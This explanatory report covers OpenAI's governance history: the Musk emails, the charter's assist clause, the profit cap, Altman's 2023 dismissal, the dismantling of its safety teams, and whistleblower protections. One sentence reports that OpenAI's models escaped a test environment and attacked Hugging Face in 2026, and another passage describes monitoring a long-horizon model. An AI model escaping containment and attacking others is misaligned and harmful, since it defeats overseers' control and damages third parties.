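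Five days later, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They warned that Musk's terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", even if he did not want that now. The founders already feared that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, and Sutskever and Brockman thought it was a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk do the same. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They admitted that they had not pressed the question of control because of the prospect of a financial return within two or three years.

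Musk replied nine minutes later that the discussions were over. He told them either to leave or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would not fund it until they firmly committed to staying. OpenAI later said that Musk had withheld money during the negotiations and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had covered salaries and operating costs. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, because he thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. He left the board in February 2018.

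OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, and in its commentary it stresses that he demanded control more than that he expected this control to shrink soon. But the "Honest Thoughts" email is also a court exhibit, and it describes the danger clearly. Having no shareholders had not settled who would control OpenAI, and one donor could threaten its payroll by withholding his money.

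In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), and the judge dismissed his claims. The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins.

### The charter and its promise to help a rival

Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and should refuse to destroy the world in a last-minute race. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. In a charter published later that year, OpenAI said its primary duty was to humanity and promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within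 two years.

This assist clause addresses the race model directly. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but when capabilities are known, the leader's safety depends on how badly the runner-up wants to win. Suppose a leader is 0.2 ahead of OpenAI and 0.5 ahead of the next team, and every team has an enmity of 1. The leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If OpenAI drops out, the nearest rival is 0.5 behind, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.5, and the risk falls to 50%. If OpenAI's help also adds 0.3 to the leader's capability, the risk falls to 20%.

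The promise helps much less when OpenAI is the leader, because OpenAI's safety then depends on a runner-up that may have made no such promise. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, because its founders did not think they could influence AGI through safety research and policy work alone. OpenAI would keep competing until a suitable rival came close to AGI.

To use the clause, OpenAI would have to know how close a rival was, judge that the rival was trustworthy, and give up its own lead while investors and staff still hoped to win. The charter named nobody outside OpenAI to make that judgment. DeepMind was the obvious candidate in 2018, but founders who feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis would probably have struggled to call his project value-aligned.

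There is no public report of OpenAI invoking the clause. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles that neither repeat the promise nor expressly withdraw it. Altman wrote that OpenAI expected that it would at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the promise to step aside. In June, OpenAI still had the charter on its website and also described the five principles as the guide to its work. The new wording could allow a joint pause, but it sets no condition for one and does not commit OpenAI to giving up its own project.

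OpenAI also became more positive about competition. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that, from a commercial perspective, competition drives progress and helps prevent concentration of power. They proposed shared safety standards for the industry. This is closer to the approach of Askell and colleagues, in which companies keep competing but agree on a minimum level of care.

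### The profit cap of 2019

OpenAI still needed money for computers after adopting its charter. In March 2019 it moved most of its staff into OpenAI LP, a partnership in which investors and employees could own stakes. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive everything above the caps. Fortune (2019) reported that the first backers included Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation.

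In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion. If the stake earned $3 billion, the remaining $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. If it earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that the cap was meant to share the benefits of AGI and to reduce the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for unlimited profit. Suppose the same investor must choose between a careful plan that is certain to return $1 billion and a rushed plan with even odds of returning $3 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the investor would favor the rushed plan, which is worth $1.5 billion on average. If the cap limits the return to $1 billion, the rushed plan is worth only $500 million on average, so the investor prefers the careful one.

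At a tenth of those amounts, the cap makes no difference. The rushed plan is worth $150 million on average and the careful one $100 million, so the investor still prefers to rush. A 100-fold cap reduces the incentive to take risks only when returns could exceed it. Until then, investors have the same reasons to hurry as in any other startup.

The rest of the arrangement did more to protect the mission in the meantime. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, and only a minority of board members could hold financial stakes in it. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the charter first, even if that meant losing some or all of their stake. OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if investors received nothing. These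 terms gave the board real legal power, which it used to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

But OpenAI still had to find new investors, and commercial work soon became part of the plan. In March 2019 it said it would focus exclusively on developing new AI technologies instead of commercial products. By July, when Microsoft invested, Brockman was defending the idea of licensing some technology to pay for AGI research. He said OpenAI would refuse any license contrary to its mission.

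OpenAI had expected to offer lower caps as it made progress. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated the caps with each later investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were down to "single digits". The post also cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. If the increases compounded, a 100-fold cap would pass 200-fold in four years. The nonprofit's share depended on a number that OpenAI and its investors could renegotiate, and the public, which was supposed to benefit, had no part in those talks. OpenAI abandoned the cap in its October 2025 restructuring.

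## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive, November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Five days later he was back in the job, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. No body responsible for protecting another leading AI developer's mission is known to have taken such a drastic step.

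### What the board could do

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit elected one another, and only they could remove a director. They also controlled the for-profit company that employed the staff and took the investors' money. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, found nothing in the directors' duties that stopped them from harming investors for the sake of the mission. OpenAI had told investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit company but had no seat on the board.

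Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. The dismissal needed a majority of four, so all the directors except Altman and Brockman had to agree to it.

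Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In sworn testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That happened after several other directors left in quick succession.

### Five days in November

Altman learned of his dismissal at noon on Friday, on a video call with every director except Brockman. The board also removed Brockman as chair, and he quit the same day. In public the directors said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The board told Microsoft a few minutes before announcing the decision.

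OpenAI's executives urged the directors to reverse the decision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Sutskever remembers Toner making this argument. He testified that he could imagine extreme cases in which it would be right, but that this was not one of them.

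Microsoft and a group of investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital also pressed for Altman's return. That weekend the directors spoke with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. In a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner said she had not arranged the call and disputed his recollection that the others had favored a merger. The talks soon ended over practical obstacles that Sutskever could not identify. A merger with a rival the directors trusted would have resembled OpenAI's assist clause, although there is no report that anyone invoked it.

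On Sunday the directors appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who used to run the video-streaming site Twitch. They told staff that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Within hours Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated both men.

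The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and the former Twitter chairman Bret Taylor and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### The directors' reasons and Altman's answer

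The directors explained the dismissal much more fully in later interviews and at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she also mentioned complaints from two of his senior managers and said he had manipulated the board's processes.

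Toner said the board learned from social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. In a 2024 podcast interview, she said Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund. In October 2023, Toner published a paper that criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. McCauley testified that Altman then misled another director by saying McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

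Sutskever collected much of the evidence. At the request of the three outside directors, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not tell Altman about the discussions because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that she testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

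The memo had a serious weakness. One section accused Altman of misrepresenting to Murati what Kwon thought about an internal safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, Sutskever admitted that he had never asked Kwon about it and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. It had not occurred to him to speak to several other people named in the memo. He said the experience had taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge, but that he had learned no facts that changed his view. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified.

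After Altman's return, the new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They found that the previous directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

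Altman denies being dishonest. He testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". According to Quartz (2026), he said the board had given him little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming, and that he had watched years of his work "about to be destroyed". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that nobody had given him a clear reason either and that jealousy might have played a part, according to *Altman takes the stand, calls Musk's departure a morale boost*. Musk lost because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whose account was right.

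Trust and safety are hard to separate when directors depend on executives for most of what they know, though WilmerHale treated them as distinct. McCauley testified that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. If she is right, the directors had a safety reason to act even though they could not identify a dangerous model.

### Why legal authority was not enough

The directors could decide who ran OpenAI but could not make anyone work there. Many employees had a lot of money at stake. According to press reports at the time, Thrive was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. If OpenAI collapsed, the sale would not go ahead, and an employee who had hoped to sell $1 million of shares might get nothing.

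Microsoft's offer made it much easier for OpenAI's staff to leave. A threat of mass resignation is usually weak because everyone who resigns has to find another job. But according to Fan and Nguyen, the staff wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them of positions for all OpenAI employees. They could keep their colleagues, their leader and their salaries. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a license to much of its technology, so it could plausibly restart the work.

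The threat also grew stronger with every signature. OpenAI would have carried on if ten people had left, but if 700 had left, the remaining 70 would have owned shares in a company with almost nobody to build its products. Once most employees had signed, the rest had a reason to join them, even if they believed the directors.

Not everyone signed because of money. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to save the company from destruction and was not worried about his own shares. The staff also wrote that the directors were not competent to oversee OpenAI, and rejected the claim that the company was moving too fast to be safe.

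The directors did little to win over employees. They accused Altman, a popular leader, of a lack of candor and gave no examples. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", so he was unprepared for a revolt. Because the directors had planned the vote in secret, Altman could not block it, but they also could not win allies among the staff and investors beforehand. Afterward, they would have struggled to publish their evidence without exposing Murati, who had supplied much of it. She was already in contact with Altman about his possible return, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. By Monday, Murati and Sutskever, the two executives best placed to support the directors' case, had signed the letter against them.

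Holding out would not have served the mission either. The nonprofit would have kept OpenAI's name and legal rights, but Altman would have led most of the same researchers at Microsoft, where no board had a duty to protect the mission. This weakens Toner's argument that the mission could justify OpenAI's destruction, because closing the company would not have stopped its work.

The directors did have some bargaining power, because only they could reappoint Altman and choose their successors. The deal they negotiated kept D'Angelo on the board, kept Altman and Brockman off it at first, and led to the outside investigation. At the trial, Altman said that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed the new board, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. In an earlier podcast interview, however, he said that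 the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure.

### The case that guardians do too little

Critics usually expect mission guardians to be too weak. Soon after Altman's return, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita wrote that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI developers need so much investment. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, develops this criticism. It takes its central idea from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" to describe how public companies gradually abandon social commitments under market pressure.

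In their theory, this can happen even when shareholders mean well. Suppose a bidder plans to raise a company's profits by polluting, and offers a shareholder $500 more than her shares are worth. She would give up $2,000 to prevent the pollution if the decision were hers alone. But if her shares have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the outcome, she counts the damage as $2 and sells. Managers can predict this, so they pollute first to raise profits and avoid a takeover. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximize profit.

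OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by weakening their shareholders. The note argues that they overlooked "superstakeholders", groups that the company depends on and that also have a large stake in its profits. At OpenAI these were Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and employees who held shares. The example of the polluting bidder also fits the staff letter. An employee who had doubts about Altman could reasonably think that one signature out of 700 would make no difference to the mission, but that refusing to sign might hurt them personally.

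This theory explains well who defeated the board, but not why the board acted. It predicts that directors under commercial pressure will give way gradually. These four instead took the most drastic step available to them, even though it put billions of dollars of other people's money at risk.

### The case that guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter offer an explanation for the decision itself. Guardians appoint their own successors, so investors cannot remove them. They also have no financial incentive to pursue the mission, because nobody can measure it the way profit is measured. Fried and Reiter argue that such people may do too little, but may also act recklessly, harm investors and achieve the opposite of what they wanted. They call this outcome "double trouble".

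Their main comparison is Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream company known for its progressive politics. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, Unilever agreed to give nine of the 11 board seats to independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors oversaw the social mission and the brand's integrity, while Unilever controlled finances and operations. The two sides kept their disputes private for two decades. The independent directors say they persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008.

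In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's board decided to end sales in the occupied Palestinian territories, and the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever objected. Israeli law barred the licensee from refusing to sell in only some places, so Fried and Reiter argue that leaving the territories meant leaving Israel as well. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, although it had also reported disappointing results. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, against the directors' wishes. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, and by early 2026 all the independent directors had lost their seats or resigned.

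At both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, the guardians made a drastic decision and lost to people who could bypass them. Unilever used its control of the Ben & Jerry's business, and OpenAI's staff used Microsoft's offer to hire them. But OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss their chief executive, while the Ben & Jerry's directors had narrow powers that they may have exceeded. The Ben & Jerry's directors also worked with Unilever for 20 years before the arrangement collapsed.

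The comparison has other limits. Fried and Reiter found only three companies in which guardians can override investors to pursue a mission sharply at odds with profit, and the third is Anthropic. They exclude the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey, which also have controlling foundations or trusts, because those bodies' missions mostly match investors' interests. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves only two failures from which to draw a general lesson. Fried also gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.

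Fried and Reiter doubt that either collapse would have happened if investors had appointed the directors. That is probably true, but directors chosen by investors would also have had less reason to defend the mission. Fried and Reiter favor letting investors remove the guardians, as at Anthropic, and acknowledge that this has the same problem, since it makes guardians less likely to act recklessly but more likely to be timid.

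### Whether OpenAI became less safe

Fried and Reiter write that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe" by the dismissal. Fried was less cautious when Gioino (2026) interviewed him for *Harvard Law*, a Fortune article. He said that "overall safety has been harmed by the guardians' attempt to increase safety". His evidence is that Altman is still at OpenAI, while the directors who cared most about safety and several leading researchers have gone. Sutskever left in May 2024 and Murati later that year, and both founded competing companies. Caputo wrote in October 2024 that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since the change of board.

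It is hard to show that the dismissal caused these departures. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI years earlier, before anyone had tried to dismiss Altman. Commercial growth after ChatGPT might have driven safety researchers away under any board.

Altman's critics on the board also had reason to think that their majority would not last if they did nothing. Sutskever admitted that he had at one point supported removing Toner. If she had left and an ally of Altman's had replaced her, his critics would have had three votes out of six, too few to dismiss him.

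Staff departures are also an indirect measure of safety. To show that OpenAI became less safe, Fried and Reiter would need evidence that it released riskier models or cut back its precautions, and that it would not have done so if the board had kept Altman. They do not provide this, so their claim is plausible but unproven. There is stronger evidence that the directors damaged their own ability to oversee OpenAI, since three of the four lost their seats. Later boards also know that staff can defeat a dismissal by threatening to leave.

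The directors could have acted on behavior they considered dishonest without firing Altman right away. They could have hired investigators before the vote, interviewed the people named in Sutskever's memo or given Altman written conditions for staying. Each option carried the risk that Altman would organize against them first. But an investigation would have given them firsthand evidence and a reason they could explain to the staff.

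### The former directors' case for regulation

Toner and McCauley stood by the dismissal in a May 2024 article for The Economist, *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*. They had joined the board cautiously hoping that OpenAI's structure could be a model for responsible AI development, but had come to believe that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They wanted governments to regulate AI, and warned that leading companies might try to shape the rules to shut out competitors. At the 2026 trial, McCauley said it was "very suboptimal" for one chief executive to make all the decisions when the public good was at stake, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that carries news.

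The directors' own mistakes weaken the argument somewhat. A more experienced board might have checked its evidence, prepared the staff and won, so the defeat does not prove that every company will fail to govern itself. Regulators would also face some of the same difficulties as directors. They too would depend on developers for much of their information, and Toner testified at the trial that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" (Lopatto, 2026).

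Regulation could have removed the pressure that defeated OpenAI's board. The staff could escape the board's authority by moving to Microsoft, but a safety law covering both companies would still have applied there.

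## Safety teams and staff dissent, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's employees defeated its board in November 2023 because almost all of them threatened to leave together. The few dozen who worked on long-term safety had much less bargaining power. Between 2023 and 2026 OpenAI divided that work among four teams: Superalignment, Preparedness, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. By February 2026 it had disbanded all of them except Preparedness, and it disputes a report that it disbanded Preparedness in July 2026.

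### Superalignment and the 20% promise

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". That much computing power may have been worth more than $1 billion.

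The team got far less. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people who knew the team's work. They said its budget never came close to 20%, and that managers routinely refused when it asked for extra graphics processors between quarterly budget meetings. *OpenAI #16* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that four people later told The New Yorker the team had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of it came from the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work.

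The wording made the promise hard to check. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, so that it owed the team 20. It could have kept the promise by delivering five units a year, or by delivering almost nothing until the fourth year and the rest then. If OpenAI had 200 units by 2024, five units would have been 2.5% of its total, and the reported 1% to 2% would have been two to four units. That is less than an even schedule would require, but the promise set no schedule, so it was not clearly broken. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team which reading was right. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, long before the four years were up.

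The team did produce some research. In an experiment published in December 2023, it used a weak model to train a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than they are. The stronger model outperformed the weak one but did worse than it would have if trained on correct answers. A source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to get it more chips. Five of Kahn's sources said the chip shortage got worse after that. Their accounts give some support to Fried and Reiter's view that the failed dismissal made OpenAI less safe, although another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

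Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, to other teams. Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI would emphasize testing the models it was building over theories about controlling future ones. That strategy is defensible, but OpenAI had announced a different one and then gave it too few chips. Leike later called the team "a pretty effective retention tool".

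### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world could handle increasingly powerful AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, partly because he wanted to publish more freely. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's economic research went to the company's new chief economist, but Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go. One of them, a policy researcher who had been at OpenAI for more than three years, soon left because she thought she could pursue its mission better from outside.

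Altman had announced the Mission Alignment team a month earlier, on September 25, with the researcher Joshua Achiam in charge. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting OpenAI's stated mission. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a more technical description from OpenAI that included making AI systems "consistently aligned with human values". Some journalists therefore saw the team as Superalignment's successor, but it had seven employees and OpenAI had not promised it comparable compute. In early 2026, OpenAI moved the team's employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist", a post he resigned that July.

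Neither team is known to have had the power to block a release. Brundage and Achiam could tell executives that the company was unprepared or drifting from its mission, and the executives could then dissolve either team without changing any written rule.

### Preparedness and the 2026 merger

The Preparedness team had more direct influence on products because it tested models for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, under OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI set up the team in October 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A larger group, Safety Systems, worked on deploying current models safely, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023).

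OpenAI's Preparedness team had trouble keeping a leader. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced Madry in July 2024 and stepped down in spring 2025. The AI newsletter Obsolete noticed the change on his LinkedIn page, where he wrote that he had become an intern at OpenAI to go back to building things. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, took over governance of the work. OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness in early 2026.

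In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who already led alignment research and became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, told staff that he was leaving. Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese. In a memo obtained by WIRED, chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that the shorter release cycles made safety work harder to coordinate. The reorganization was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

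In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for separate risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

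The two accounts mostly agree about who does the work. They differ over whether a set of specialists with a common boss still counts as a team. Before OpenAI replied, Constantin had written that no single team now saw the whole picture. Jain could see it, if she did report the specialists' findings to one place. But she also ran the rest of safety systems, and a dedicated head of preparedness would have had more time to notice that two moderate risks added up to a serious one. OpenAI did not say in its statement whether its head of preparedness still had that job.

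By mid-August the company had also lost Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had been there less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes a source who saw the executive departures as a whole as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Another explanation is that safety leaders disagreed with management and gave up. The departures alone don't show which explanation is right, and different people probably left for different reasons.

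### What Microsoft and Meta cut

Microsoft broke up such a team before OpenAI did. In March 2023 it laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The team had about 30 people in 2020, but a reorganization in October 2022 moved most of them to other groups and left seven. An executive told the team at the time that Microsoft's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly.

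Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules, and said it was investing more in responsible AI overall. Former members of the smaller team thought the rules were not enough, because product staff often did not know how to apply them. They had also warned that an image generator could take work from artists, and suggested blocking prompts that named living artists. Employees said Microsoft began testing the product publicly without that protection. Microsoft said it had made other changes to address their concerns.

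In November 2023, Meta broke up its central Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group that builds its generative AI products. A spokesperson said this would help Meta scale up its efforts, and that the staff would keep working on responsible AI across the company. Microsoft, by contrast, had kept a central office for rules and cut people who worked closely with designers. OpenAI's merger in 2026 was closer to Meta's approach. All three companies made these changes while hurrying to release new AI products.

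### Separate teams or safety staff inside product groups

A separate safety team has its own boss, who can object to a release without defying the person responsible for shipping it. Its members can also work on problems that no current product has, as Superalignment did. The best-known evidence for separation comes from the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The board found that NASA's safety organization depended on the shuttle program for its funding. It recommended an independent engineering authority that would have its own funding, have no responsibility for schedules or costs, and have to approve any exception to technical requirements.

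By that standard, Superalignment was hardly independent. It had its own name and leaders, but the executives who controlled its compute also needed chips for products. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against independent teams, though it does show that a separate team has little protection without a secure budget.

A separate review also fails if people can go around it, and reviewers can refuse a release only if they know it is about to happen. According to The New Yorker, Microsoft launched an early version of ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety review. Altman did not mention this during hours of briefings with OpenAI's board, and a director learned of it from an employee after a meeting. Mowshowitz quotes Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, as saying the requirement "was kind of completely ignored".

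The main argument for putting safety staff inside research and product groups is that they can see a model while it is still in training, when problems are easier to fix, and can suggest changes that engineers will make. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that Chen told WIRED the merger would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

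OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which the company had begun to use internally. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, so the company paused access. It used the failures to build new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. A safety team that worked apart from the researchers and only ran the standard tests would probably have missed these problems. But OpenAI also had to be willing to stop using the model, and close contact between safety staff and researchers does not guarantee that.

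Safety staff risk losing the ability to say no. In *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary on the merger, aidatumpoint points out that the safety teams now report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. A safety manager who wants to delay a model must therefore persuade executives who are also responsible for getting it built. They may well agree, especially if the model has a flaw that would embarrass the company, but they have more reason to refuse when the concern is an unlikely disaster and a competitor is about to release something similar.

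A company could combine integrated and separate safety teams. Engineers inside product groups could find and fix problems, and a small office with its own budget could decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Caputo's proposal for safety staff who report directly to the board would allow this. The office would need the right to see training plans and internal test results, or it would learn about problems too late. Nobody has published a comparison of how often separate and integrated teams delay AI models, so the case for this mixed design rests on individual episodes and experience in other industries.

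### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Safety staff who lose an argument inside a company can still tell people outside it, but OpenAI had made that very expensive for former employees. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed in May 2024 that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or lose their vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned). Even after signing, they could lose it if they criticized OpenAI or acknowledged that the clause existed.

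Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders, and he refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Few people can afford such a loss, so the silence of other former employees had not been good evidence that they were satisfied.

Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Days later, Vox published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. He may have signed them without reading every clause, but the terms were in OpenAI's own legal documents and its staff had used them to press people to sign. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the ban on criticism.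 That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar bans and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because these mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

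- Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that people had earned.
- Staff could report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organization.
- Current and former employees could criticize the company openly if they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

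Companies find the fourth principle hardest to accept. An employee may misjudge a risk, and a published secret could help a competitor or a hacker. The signatories tried to limit these risks by making publication a last resort and asking staff not to release confidential information unnecessarily. However, their proposal did not specify who would decide that the other channels had failed.

### Later protections and dismissals

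OpenAI published a policy for raising concerns in October 2024. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing the policy let outsiders hold the company to it, though the company could easily change it.

California went further with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who reports a problem monthly updates on their response.

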